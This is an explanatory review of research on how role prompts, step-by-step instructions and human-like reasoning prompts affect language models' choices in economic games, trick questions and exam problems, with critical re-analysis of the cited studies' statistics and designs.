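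The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a plausible range from about 1 point to nearly 8. Even that range may be unreliable, because the researchers grouped the errors by question and six questions are few for that method. The average gain could also come from a few large changes. Twelve models and six questions make 72 pairings, and if three of them had gone from never rational to always rational while the rest stayed the same, the average gain would have been 4.2 points. In that case, a user of one particular model might see no effect or a complete reversal.

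The retail role made choices less rational but not clearly more human-like. Rational answers fell by 3.9 points, while human-like answers rose by 1.5, well within the error. Like the "human player" prompt in the number game, the role doesn't describe how such a person decides. More detailed descriptions have worked better. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) gave three newer models the measured traits of 1,000 Americans, and the models' choices in a bargaining game moved closer to people's.

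### Spelling out the calculation

If naming expected utility helps a little, explaining how to compute it ought to help more. Bini and colleagues wrote a longer prompt that kept the role and added a procedure. For each option, the model had to:

1. list every level of total wealth that could result, including what the investor already owned;
2. compute the utility of each, using a function that rises more and more slowly as wealth grows;
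3. weight each utility by its probability;
4. add up the results.

It then had to choose the option with the highest total and show the steps.

The researchers tested this prompt on three questions from prospect theory: the paired gambles, the bet to win 110 dollars or lose 100, and the 1-in-1,000 chance. On these questions, the role alone had raised rational answers by 4.0 points. Adding the four steps lowered them by 9.9 points compared with the role alone, with a standard error of 7.4. This result is compatible with anything from a 24-point loss to a 5-point gain, so it doesn't show that the steps did harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely. The paper doesn't estimate the effect of the role and steps together against a prompt with no instruction.

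Another long prompt clearly backfired. It assigned the rational investor role, summarized prospect theory's main findings, and told the model to avoid the mistakes they describe. Rational answers fell by 29 points and human-like answers rose by 20.

Bini and colleagues explain the result as information overload, meaning that extra material gets in the way even when it is true and useful. They point to a similar result in a forecasting task. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted the next values of a random series from a chart, and they estimated quite accurately how strongly each value depended on the last. When the researchers explained the formula behind the series, the models overestimated that dependence, as people do. In the original experiment with people, the explanation made no difference. Overload could account for both of the models' results, but so could other explanations,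 because the prompts differ in content as well as length.

A more ordinary explanation may be the answer format. Every reply had to follow a template with four fields in a fixed order: the choice, the model's confidence, an explanation of under 50 words, and the type of reasoning. These models therefore had to choose before writing any of the calculation meant to produce the choice. Wei and colleagues had found that reasoning hardly helped when it came after the answer. The template also left no room for working outside its fields, and 50 words is not much space for applying four steps to two options. For the paired gambles, though, the explanation of the gain version came before the choice in the loss version. This account is conjecture, but it would be easy to test by moving the explanation field to the top of the template.

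The calculation may also have been too sensitive to small errors. The prompts don't specify the investor's wealth or utility function, so the model has to choose both. If it assumes savings of 10,000 dollars and logarithmic utility, the sure option in the paired gambles has an expected utility of 9.3501 and the gamble 9.3492. In the 1-in-1,000 question, the figures are 9.2108 for the sure 5 dollars and 9.2107 for the gamble. A small arithmetic error can reverse either answer, and a model that reports a tie is nearly right. Nobody has shown that the models made such errors here.

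The model may have imitated the behavior described in the summary of prospect theory, which contains several paragraphs on how people choose and one sentence telling the model not to choose that way. This explanation is also a guess.

Newer models can calculate before they answer. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), people and models had to find the one button among four that lit up red 90 per cent of the time, when the other three did so half the time. They tried buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then chose one. Across eight reasoning models, raising the reasoning effort from low to high cut the losses from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but cut the losses from trying the wrong buttons by only 3.0. Given the evidence after 15 rounds, GPT-5's final choice had a 52 per cent chance of being right at low effort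 and an 80 per cent chance at high effort.

This experiment tests beliefs instead of preferences and changes a setting instead of the wording, so it doesn't repeat the investor experiment. But it suggests that calculating first can help a model, at least where the evidence favours one answer. More mathematics has worked less well where the answer depends on taste. In Ge and colleagues' gambles, for example, asking for a mathematical explanation often backfired. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) reviewed attempts to make models more rational with tools and further training, and concluded that none had fully succeeded.

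### What an "analytical" label can prove

In the last field of the template, each model had to label its own reasoning "A" for mostly intuitive or "B" for mostly analytical. Bini and colleagues used these labels to investigate how the role affected the answers. On the preference questions, the rational role raised the share of "B" labels by 11.4 percentage points and the share of answers with a stated confidence above 0.9 by 6.6 points. The retail role lowered both shares, by 8.0 and 6.0 points respectively.

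The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether an effect disappears after accounting for an intermediate step. Answers labelled "B" were 40 percentage points more likely to be rational. After the researchers accounted for the label and confidence, the role's effect shrank from 4.3 points to less than 0.1. They conclude that the role works through confidence and the type of reasoning. The arithmetic is consistent with this. The role added 11.4 "B" labels per hundred answers, and if each added 0.40 rational answers, together they would add about 4.6, roughly the whole effect.

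Yet the model writes the label last, after choosing and explaining its answer, so the label can't have guided the choice. The label might reflect an analytical process that happened earlier, or it might just describe the explanation next to it. A model that has picked the rational option and mentioned expected values will naturally label its reasoning analytical, whatever led to the pick. The role sentence also names a mathematical framework, which could encourage the "B" label even when nothing else changes. The role added about eleven "B" labels per hundred answers but only four rational answers, so much of the relabelling probably came with no change in the answer.

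The researchers assigned the role but left the labels to the models, so the 40-point link could also reflect differences between questions. The analysis adjusts for differences between models but not for these. The bet to win 110 dollars or lose 100 can be answered by calculating the average gain (5 dollars), and GPT-4 always answered it rationally. The urn question gives a model little to calculate, and all four large models always answered it as people do. If models tend to write "B" on questions like the bet and "A" on questions like the urn, the label will predict rational answers even if switching to analysis never changes a choice. The role's effect would then seem to run through the label only because of how the calculation works.

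The result shows that the role changed how models described their reasoning, but it leaves open whether the role changed their method. Checking the explanations for actual calculations would give better evidence than a letter, though Guiomar and colleagues note from earlier research that even a full reasoning trace can differ from the process that produced the answer.

### Algebra and trick questions

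A mathematical instruction worked better in an older experiment. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems whose quick, intuitive answers are wrong. In one of their variants, a rice cooker and a food processor cost 200 dollars together, the food processor costs 40 dollars more than the rice cooker, and the task is to find the price of the rice cooker. The intuitive answer is 200 − 40 = 160 dollars. But if the rice cooker costs x, then x + (x + 40) = 200, so x is 80.

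The researchers wrote 150 new problems of this kind so that models couldn't recite the answers to the famous ones. People solved 38 per cent and fell for the trap in 55 per cent. The GPT-3 model text-davinci-003, from just before ChatGPT, solved 5 per cent and fell for the trap in 80 per cent, though nobody had asked it to answer like a person.

Then they added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem". The share of replies with written reasoning rose from 0 to 100 per cent. Correct answers rose from 5 to 28 per cent and trapped answers fell from 80 to 29 per cent, but other errors rose from 15 to 43 per cent. The instruction changed the model's method every time, but the model usually applied the new method badly. The instruction still had a much larger effect than the investor role. These problems have one right answer, and the model could write its working before giving it, which is at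 least consistent with the suspicion about the template.

The choice of words seems to have mattered as well. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) gave the same model the more general prompt "Let's think step by step" in an earlier preprint, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*. The model still gave the tempting wrong answer 71 per cent of the time and solved only 18 per cent of the problems. An instruction that named the method apparently worked better than one that only asked for steps, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of problems weren't identical. The model could do the arithmetic, since it solved all the problems like the rice cooker one when the researchers removed the misleading "more than" phrase.

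The next models needed the instruction much less. GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT solved 59 per cent of the published set and GPT-4 solved 96 per cent, usually writing out their reasoning unasked. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation, it still solved 88 per cent. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reports that a recent system called Jev picked the right option in 99 per cent of the same problems, although it had multiple-choice answers and the earlier models didn't. Jev also scored 96 per cent on control versions in which the tempting answer is correct.

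Not every recent model does so well when the trap is missing. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared riddles that need a trick with versions that don't. Claude Opus 4.6 got 98.8 per cent of the real riddles right but only 30.1 per cent of the others. It used trick-style reasoning on 78 per cent of the questions that had no trick, compared with 68 per cent for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model that largely avoided this. In 2023, a warning to look for hidden assumptions tripled GPT-3's score on questions with a false premise, such as how many animals Moses took on the Ark. The same warning might make some current models do worse, though this is a guess that would be easy to test.

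Longer reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem. In the *BrainBench* (2026) category for trick questions about the scope of a word, turning on extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's score by 13 points but lowered Claude Opus's by 20. Scores move in steps of about 6.7 points, which suggests fifteen questions per category, so the 20-point drop may be only three questions.

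## Dividing money: steady answers that change with the framing

GPT-4 asked for 19 in the number game whether researchers called it human or rational, so the wording seemed to have no effect. In a game about dividing money, several models give almost equally steady answers under any one prompt, but those answers change drastically when the prompt describes different players.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, each takes the agreed share. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose they are dividing 10 dollars in whole dollars and both care only about money. The responder will accept 1 dollar, because the alternative is nothing. The proposer, expecting this, will offer 1 dollar and keep 9. Economists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that each player's plan is the best one at every point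 in the game, including after the responder receives a low offer.

Human proposers, by contrast, offer slightly more than 40 per cent on average, and their most common offer is half, as Araujo and Uhlig (2026) note in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*

A generous offer can also be good arithmetic. If a responder accepts a share s with probability a(s), the proposer keeps on average

(1 − s) × a(s)

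of the money. Suppose responders accept a 10 per cent offer half the time and a 40 per cent offer 95 per cent of the time. The low offer then earns 0.90 × 0.50 = 45 per cent of the sum, and the high one earns 0.60 × 0.95 = 57 per cent. So a model that offers 40 per cent might be imitating people, trying to be fair, or calculating.

### Sixteen versions of one question

Araujo and Uhlig gave the proposer's role to six models from 2023 to 2025. Their sixteen prompts covered every combination of amount to divide (10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 dollars), owner of the money (the model or a user who wanted advice) and responder (another AI or a person).

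These prompts included a person as someone in the game but didn't specify a style of reasoning, so the model could reason about that person in any way. They also required a written rationale before the amounts, so these models could reason before choosing, unlike those in the investor experiment.

The researchers found three patterns. Some offers were close to the payoff-maximising minimum (they call this "Spock mode", after the *Star Trek* character), some were close to what people offer, and some were altruistic, giving away well over half. The same model could show different patterns under different prompts.

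Replies to the same prompt barely varied. Araujo and Uhlig began by running each prompt 100 times but settled on 50 because the answers and rationales were so similar. Only GPT-5 mini appears to have had 50 runs per prompt, judging by their totals, which reach 1,600 offers for one model. The table shows each model's average offer, how much it changed with the players, and how much of the variation in offers a formula based only on the stakes and the players could explain.

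| Model | Average offer | Change when advising a person | Change when the responder is a person | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 33% | −13 points | +27 points | 94% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | −1 (not significant) | −24 | 89% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | −10 | +7 | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | −5 | +13 | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | −72 | −2 (not significant) | 85% |
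| Mistral 7B | 62% | +1 (not significant) | +7 | 14% |

The last column is the paper's best evidence that offers varied little between replies to the same prompt but shifted a lot when the prompt changed. The formula predicts the same offer for every reply to a given prompt, so it can only explain variation between prompts. For four of the six models, it explained at least 84 per cent of the variation in offers, so repeated sampling could account for at most 16 per cent. Mistral 7B was the clear exception, and GPT-5 mini's offers were also somewhat more scattered.

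Llama 3.3 70B changed the most. With 10 dollars at stake and another AI as the responder, its estimated offer was about 92 per cent when it played for itself and about 20 per cent when it advised a user. Running either prompt a hundred times would give consistent replies, so someone who tried only one would conclude that the model is very generous or rather stingy, depending on which prompt they used.

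The 92 and the 20 are regression estimates, though, not offers the model actually made. The regression assumes the proposer's identity has the same effect whoever the responder is. When the researchers dropped that assumption, the estimate for two AI players rose to an impossible 101.7 per cent of the money, which they read as giving away everything. The same regression puts Gemma's offer at about minus 6 per cent when both players are people. Still, Llama's shift is too large to be a product of the method. Without the assumption, its estimated offer drops from 102 to 10 per cent against an AI and from 80 to 25 per cent against a person.

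The cause of the shift is less clear, because the advice prompts differ from the others in more than who owns the money. Only the advice prompts begin "I need your help with an economic problem", and they ask how much the user "should" propose, while the others ask how much the model does propose. The word "economic" alone might bring textbook game theory into the reply. Araujo and Uhlig used one wording for each pairing, so we don't know whether paraphrased prompts would produce the same effect.

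The size of the sum also affected the offers, although in theory the proposer should offer the minimum whatever the sum. As the sum grew, four models offered a smaller share, Gemma 3 offered a larger share, and GPT-5 mini offered the same share.

The extreme results may also be specific to these models. In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu repeated the experiment with the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two Gemini models, and all five proposed shares between 30 and 47 per cent.

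### Reasons for giving most of it away

The written rationales make the altruistic offers look less altruistic. Many give avoiding rejection as the main reason for a large offer. Mistral 7B, for example, advised a user to keep 1 dollar and give 9 to the other player, an AI, to make sure of ending up with something. Araujo and Uhlig call this reasoning puzzling to a human observer in the abstract of their revised paper. The arithmetic supports that description, since keeping 1 dollar for certain pays more on average than offering an even split only if the other player would refuse 5 dollars more than four times in five.

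The models' own answers as responders make such caution harder to justify. When asked for the lowest share worth accepting, Llama 3.3 70B gave an average of 10 per cent and GPT-5 mini 0.2 per cent, but Mistral 7B gave 47 per cent. To estimate the cost of bad offers, Araujo and Uhlig assumed that people refuse anything under 25 per cent and that an AI refuses anything below the model's own average threshold. On those assumptions, Llama 3.3 70B gave up 96 per cent of what it could have earned when playing for itself.

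GPT-5 mini, the model closest to the equilibrium, lost almost as much for the opposite reason. When it advised one person playing against another, it lost about 92 per cent because most of its offers were too small for the other person to accept. The 25 per cent threshold is an assumption, but its exact value doesn't affect the general point that a model can follow the textbook argument perfectly and still give a user bad advice.

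The rationales changed less than the offers. When the stakes or the opponent changed, many models moved away from an equal split but still wrote about fairness. Some rationales also used game theory loosely, calling the game "zero-sum" or recommending tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, in a game with one round.

Araujo and Uhlig count the claim that a very generous split is a Nash equilibrium (the kind in the number game) among the errors. That seems a little harsh, because if the responder plans to refuse anything under 90 per cent, offering 90 per cent is the proposer's best reply. It isn't a subgame-perfect equilibrium, though, because a responder who wants money wouldn't carry out the threat. The models also gave no good reason to expect a responder with such a plan. The researchers warn that a model's rationale doesn't show how it arrived at its offer.

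### Asking the proposer to be human

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) did use a human-like instruction in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They tested ten models between February 2025 and January 2026. Their instructions came from an earlier experiment in India and spell out the argument for offering as little as possible. People who read those instructions offered only 19 per cent on average.

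Both versions of the prompt began by telling the model to respond as if it were human, and the second added "Respond as if you are human" near the end. The comparison therefore measures the effect of repeating the instruction just before the answer, and doesn't show how the models respond without any such instruction. Each model answered each version about 1,500 times.

| Model | Average offer, first version | Estimated change with the repeated instruction |
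|---|---|---|
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | +30 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 20% | +21 |
| GPT-4 | 23% | +15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | +8 |
| GPT-4o | 34% | +5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | +3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | +0.1 (not significant) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | −2.5 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | −7 |

The paper's text refers to GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but the identifiers in its appendix belong to GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

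Repeating one short sentence changed some models' offers a great deal, more than the "human player" role changed GPT-4's answers in the number game. But the offers didn't consistently become more human-like. Opus 4.1's offers already matched the Indian participants' average, and the extra sentence moved them well past it. Kimi K1.5's offers went from far too low to too high. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the models were reacting to the wording rather than drawing on an understanding of how people behave. The models may instead have based their offers on the 40 per cent or so that people offer in most ultimatum experiments, without accounting for how these instructions make people less generous.

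Under the first version, Sonnet 4.5's average offer ranged from 30 to 40 per cent, depending on the stakes. The second version asked it twice to be human, but this removed the variation that a group of people would show. All 1,500 replies offered exactly 30 per cent, at stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees.

DeepSeek-R1 was the only model whose chain of thought the researchers could show. In one example with 20 rupees to divide, the trace alternates between offering 1 rupee, which the instructions recommend, and 5 or more, which a person might offer. It mentions that proposers in real experiments often give 30 to 40 per cent, repeats several times that the user wants a human answer, and finally leans towards 5. The model weighed the request for a human-like answer against the recommendation in this example, but its most common offer under the first version of the prompt was still 1 rupee.

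Polachek and colleagues also ran the dictator game, in which the other player can't refuse. A proposer who is generous for fear of rejection should give less in this game, but only five of the ten models did. GPT-4 gave away 48 to 50 per cent as a dictator and only 17 to 32 per cent when the other player could refuse. The researchers interpret this as a failure of strategic reasoning. They may be right, but the ultimatum instructions contain a longer argument for a low offer, which could have lowered GPT-4's offers by itself.

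### Five degrees of selfishness

A more detailed role can specify how much the character cares about other people. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) wrote five such profiles and gave them to 17 open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. The profiles come from research on the "dark factor" of personality, a measure of how far people put their own interests first at others' expense. The level 1 prompt describes the model as prioritising fairness and cooperation over personal gain, while the level 5 prompt describes it as ruthlessly pursuing its own interests.

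Proposers had 40 euros and could offer the other player either half or 8 euros. Responders faced the 32–8 split and could accept or refuse it.

| Profile | Fair offers | Acceptance of the 32–8 split |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, least selfish | 91% | 69% |
| Level 3 | 42% | 92% |
| Level 5, most selfish | 17% | 75% |

As proposers, all 17 models made fewer fair offers as the profile's selfishness level rose. The overall drop was about a third steeper than among people with different scores on the personality measure. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 barely changed the results. At the two most selfish levels, 12 of the models chose the selfish split more than 99 per cent of the time.

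The result was even starker in a smaller check with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. Both models always offered the fair split at levels 1 and 2 and never at levels 3, 4 and 5. The level 2 profile describes someone who is occasionally self-interested but tends to prefer cooperation, while the level 3 profile describes someone who balances their own interests with other people's. This modest difference in wording reversed every reply, although a person who balances both interests could easily choose either split.

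Responders' decisions didn't follow the profile in this way. Acceptance rose up to level 3 and then fell, although a ruthless player has every reason to take 8 euros over nothing. Ferraz and colleagues describe these rates as flat, but a rise of 23 points and a fall of 16 is hardly flat. The average also hides large differences. Five models accepted every offer at every level, while others became more or less willing as the profile grew more selfish. The profile alone explained 37 per cent of the variance in proposers' choices and 4 per cent in responders'. (The human comparison is murky, because the paper describes selfish people as readier to accept in one place and readier to refuse in another.)

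The justifications changed with the personality profile in both roles. Between levels 1 and 5, the share that mentioned "fairness" fell from 89 to 9 per cent, and the share that mentioned "gain" rose from 30 to 73 per cent. Ferraz and colleagues infer that the models take in the personality and reason from it, but that something stops it from affecting the responder's decision. They suggest that personality has little influence when the payoffs are clear, and that safety training may limit how far the models adopt the most selfish personalities.

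The order of the text weakens this inference, as it did for the labels in the investor experiment. Each model gave its decision first and then justified it in one or two sentences. A model can write selfish-sounding reasons for accepting 8 euros as easily as principled ones. The word counts show only that the profile changed the form of the explanation.

The difference between the roles also has a simpler possible explanation. The profiles give proposers fairly direct guidance, since someone who puts fairness first will split evenly, but they don't cover punishing an unfair offer. A cooperative person might refuse the 8 euros on principle or accept them to avoid costing the other player 32, and either choice fits the profile.

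A second experiment supports this reading. For five of the models, the researchers rewrote the responder's profiles to say what the personality meant for the decision. The least selfish responder was described as feeling compelled to react to unfair treatment even at a cost, and the most selfish one as regarding 8 euros as objectively better than nothing. The correlation between selfishness and acceptance rose from −0.29 to +0.46. So the assigned personality can affect the responder's decision if the prompt explains how it bears on that decision. But such a prompt almost gives the model the answer, which is the danger Manning and Horton described in the dictator game. The acceptance rates of all five models also moved further from people's.

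A role instruction seems to change a model's vocabulary very easily. It also changes the model's decision when the role description already suggests one of the options, but its effect is much less predictable when the model has to work out what such a person would do.

### Predicting the other player first

Researchers can ask for that working-out directly, without assigning the model a role. Akata, Schulz and colleagues did this in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), using a game called the Battle of the Sexes. Two players choose between football and ballet. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the points are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets any points. People who play repeatedly often learn to take turns.

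The models were GPT-4, two GPT-3 models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, all from 2022 and 2023. They played ten rounds at temperature zero and answered with a single token. When GPT-4 scored more for matching on football and its opponent alternated between the two options, GPT-4 chose football every time. It therefore matched its opponent in only five rounds and earned 50 points. Alternating with its opponent would have earned it 85.

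GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option even when Akata and colleagues changed the names and order of the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, and tried two cover stories. It could predict the opponent's moves but didn't use those predictions to choose its own. When asked to predict the opponent's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, and when it observed the same game between two other players, it was right from round 3.

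The researchers then told GPT-4 to predict the other player's move and choose its own based on that prediction, a method they call social chain of thought. GPT-4 began to alternate in round 5 and matched its opponent in eight of the ten rounds, which is worth 71 points.

This instruction changed GPT-4's answers by changing its method. It helped GPT-4 act both more human and more rationally, although it asked for neither. In games with 195 people, GPT-4 coordinated more often when it predicted its partner's move first. Its partners also scored higher and were more likely to believe they were playing with another person. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better individually by betraying the other, the instruction slightly increased mutual cooperation but left people's scores about the same.

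The four-step procedure in the investor experiment also prescribed a method, but with no clear benefit. One difference is that GPT-4 predicted the other player's move before choosing its own, whereas the investor's template put the choice first. Another is that GPT-4 could already do the step the instruction asked for. Models that write a long reasoning trace may predict the other player's move unprompted, in which case the instruction would add little, but Akata and colleagues tested no such model.

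## Problems with one right answer: step-by-step and human-sounding reasoning

Nobody can mark an offer of 40 per cent right or wrong. Exam questions have an answer key, so if an instruction improves a model's reasoning, more of its answers should be correct. (This is an indirect test, since a correct answer can follow from invalid steps.)

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the most familiar reasoning instruction, "Think step by step", on eight models from 2024 and 2025. The instruction doesn't specify whether the reasoning should be human-like or mathematical. The models answered the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level biology, physics and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times under each of three prompts. The direct prompt told the model to give only the answer, without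 explanation or thinking. The step-by-step prompt included "Think step by step". The default prompt had neither instruction and also left out the fixed answer format used in the other two.

| Model | Type | Change in average accuracy, step-by-step against direct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ordinary | +13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | +4.4 (not significant) |
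| o4-mini | Reasoning | +3.1 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | −3.3 |

The other two ordinary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gained between 4.4 and 11.7.

A higher average didn't always mean more dependable answers. The researchers also counted the questions each model got right all 25 times. By that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1, but Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 13.1. Small lapses on easy questions are enough to cause such a fall. A model that answers a question correctly 99 per cent of the time has a 78 per cent chance of getting it right all 25 times, and at 97 per cent the chance is only 47 per cent. If accuracy on a hard question rises from 20 to 60 per cent, the average goes up a lot, but the count of perfect scores barely changes.

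The researchers' summary marks all these changes with a per cent sign, which could mean percentage points or a proportion of the earlier score. Percentage points are much more likely, because a fall of 13.1 points is 26 questions out of 198, and the changes of 17.2, 10.1, 7.1 and 5.6 in the number of reliably answered questions also correspond to whole numbers. So o3-mini probably gave about three more correct answers in every hundred.

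The summary doesn't give the bounds of the confidence intervals. Repeating each question 25 times removes most of the sampling noise, but 198 questions is still a small sample. If, hypothetically, the instruction's effect on the success rate varied across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average effect would be 20/√198, or about 1.4 points. The 95 per cent interval around o3-mini's gain would then run from about 0.1 to 5.7 points. The example shows why a change of three points in either direction deserves little weight.

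### Asking for what the model already does

A little algebra explains why the instruction does so little for a reasoning model. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning in a share r of its replies. It is right with probability a when it reasons and b when it doesn't, so its accuracy is

r × a + (1 − r) × b

An instruction that raises the share from r₀ to r₁ improves accuracy by

(r₁ − r₀) × (a − b)

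If a is 55 per cent and b is 40 per cent, a model that never reasons unless asked gains 15 points from an instruction that always makes it reason, while one that already reasons in nine replies out of ten gains only 1.5. A reasoning model writes a trace every time, so r₀ is 1 and the gain is zero, however useful the reasoning is. Telling o3-mini to answer "without thinking" probably shortens the reply but doesn't switch off the trace.

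The ordinary models' large gains look less impressive because they were measured against a prompt that forbade explanation. When Meincke and colleagues neither asked for nor forbade reasoning, many of these models wrote some out anyway. Part of the apparent benefit of asking for steps therefore comes from the comparison prompt, which lowered performance by forbidding them.

The algebra assumes that the instruction changes only whether a model reasons, but it may also change how long or in what way the model reasons. It evidently had some such effect on reasoning models, because their replies took 20 to 80 per cent longer (10 to 20 seconds). A gain of at most three points does not justify that delay.

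"Think step by step" became known for improving older models' answers, mainly in mathematics. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers from 2024. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, accuracy was 56.8 per cent with the reasoning and 56.1 without it.

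The researchers then tested 14 models. On MMLU, a broad exam covering subjects from law to physics, as much as 95 per cent of the total gain from step-by-step reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the reply. They traced the benefit mostly to carrying out calculations and less to planning them. Results were even better when a model wrote the plan and a separate program did the calculating.

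### When thinking in words does harm

Psychologists have found that people do worse on some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave six such tasks to models of that year. On three of them, the models also did worse when they wrote out their reasoning.

One of the three tasks uses an artificial grammar, a hidden set of rules that generates strings of letters. The model sees 15 strings and must say whether a new one follows the same rules. GPT-4o was right 87.5 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 64.4 per cent when it reasoned first. Guessing would score 50 per cent. On a smaller set of these problems, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7 per cent, while GPT-4o scored 94 per cent without reasoning. These are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. In another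 task, all six vision models got worse at recognising faces when they reasoned in words, though for one of them the drop could have been due to chance.

The third task shows most clearly what went wrong. The model had to sort ten vehicles into two classes, with feedback, and repeat the list until it got every one right. One feature predicted the class of about eight vehicles in ten. Each vehicle also had its own licence plate, so the model could get them all right by remembering which plate went with which class. GPT-4o learned the list in 2.9 passes on average when it answered directly, but it needed 12.5 when it reasoned before each answer, and often it hadn't finished after the permitted 15. Its score stuck at eight out of ten, which is what it would get by relying on the one predictive feature. The model did as well with reasoning as without it only when the prompt firmly told it to match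 licence plates.

On the other three tasks, the models' results did not match the human pattern. People get worse at spotting a contradiction after trying to explain it away, but GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of contradictions rose from 53 to 94 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that it could draw on formal logic, which the people in the earlier studies had not studied. Step-by-step reasoning can therefore reproduce a human weakness even when the prompt doesn't ask for human-like reasoning, but only on some tasks.

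### The same sum in two voices

An instruction can also ask for reasoning that sounds like a person's. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) wrote a long prompt asking for "natural, exploratory, and human-like" work on mathematics problems. The prompt supplied phrases of doubt, such as "Hmm, let me see" and "Wait, does this actually work?" A model can use these phrases without doing the other human-like things the prompt asked for, which included trying several approaches, testing a small case and substituting the answer back into the problem.

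Suppose a cyclist rides 60 kilometres to a town at 30 kilometres an hour and rides back at 20. What is the average speed for the whole trip? In a mathematical voice, a model might write:

> Let v₁ = 30 and v₂ = 20. The mean is (v₁ + v₂)/2 = 50/2 = 25. The average speed is 25 km/h.

In a human voice, it might write:

> Hmm, let me see. Thirty going out, twenty coming home, so it should land in the middle. Wait, does this actually work? Halfway between them is 25. Yep, 25 km/h checks out.

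Both versions use the same method, and both answers are wrong. The second version is worded as if it checks the answer, but it doesn't, because no step in it could have given a result other than 25. The symbols in the mathematical version don't make it more rigorous.

A real check compares the answer with something that could contradict it:

> The ride out takes 60/30 = 2 hours and the ride back takes 60/20 = 3 hours, so the trip takes 5 hours in total. At 25 km/h, the full 120 kilometres would take 4.8 hours, so 25 is too fast. The average is 120/5 = 24 km/h.

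This passage changes the method and the answer, and it would do so in either voice.

### Human-like reasoning as teaching material

Du and colleagues tested whether a human-like prompt produces reasoning good enough to teach another model. They used their prompt with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, and had it attempt each of 50 competition problems 1,024 times. They kept the correct solutions that were 1,000 to 8,000 tokens long, fine-tuned a related base model on them, and tested it on 256 new problems with 64 attempts at each. For comparison, they trained the same base model on only 50 solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model.

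The table gives the average accuracy of a single attempt, and then the accuracy of the commonest answer among the 64.

| Training material | Solutions | Average tokens | Single attempt | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like prompt | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| Same prompt plus 20 QwQ examples | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| The row above, edited to add self-checks | 4,953 | 1,384 | 12.1% | 15.6% |
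| The same solutions, edited to add errors and corrections | 4,953 | 1,406 | 11.1% | 15.2% |
| Written by people, first version | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Written by people, fourth version | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| QwQ | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| QwQ, stock phrases removed | 50 | 3,279 | 18.7% | 33.2% |
| QwQ, wrong final answers | 50 | 3,303 | 21.2% | 33.6% |

Training on thousands of solutions from the human-like prompt only brought the model level with Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger ordinary model that scored 11.7 per cent. Training on fifty solutions from QwQ, the reasoning model, worked far better. The trained model did almost exactly as well when the researchers deleted QwQ's ten most common phrases, including "but wait", from its solutions. Adding such phrases to the ordinary model's solutions didn't help.

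Length explains little or none of the gap. QwQ solutions that averaged 2,421 tokens still gave 19.7 per cent, while longer solutions by people gave about 5. A more plausible explanation is that ordinary models and reasoning models reason differently in their written solutions. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) labels the stages of these solutions and finds that ordinary models spend most of their text carrying out a plan, while reasoning models alternate between exploring and verifying. Du and colleagues describe the self-checks added by editing as superficial.

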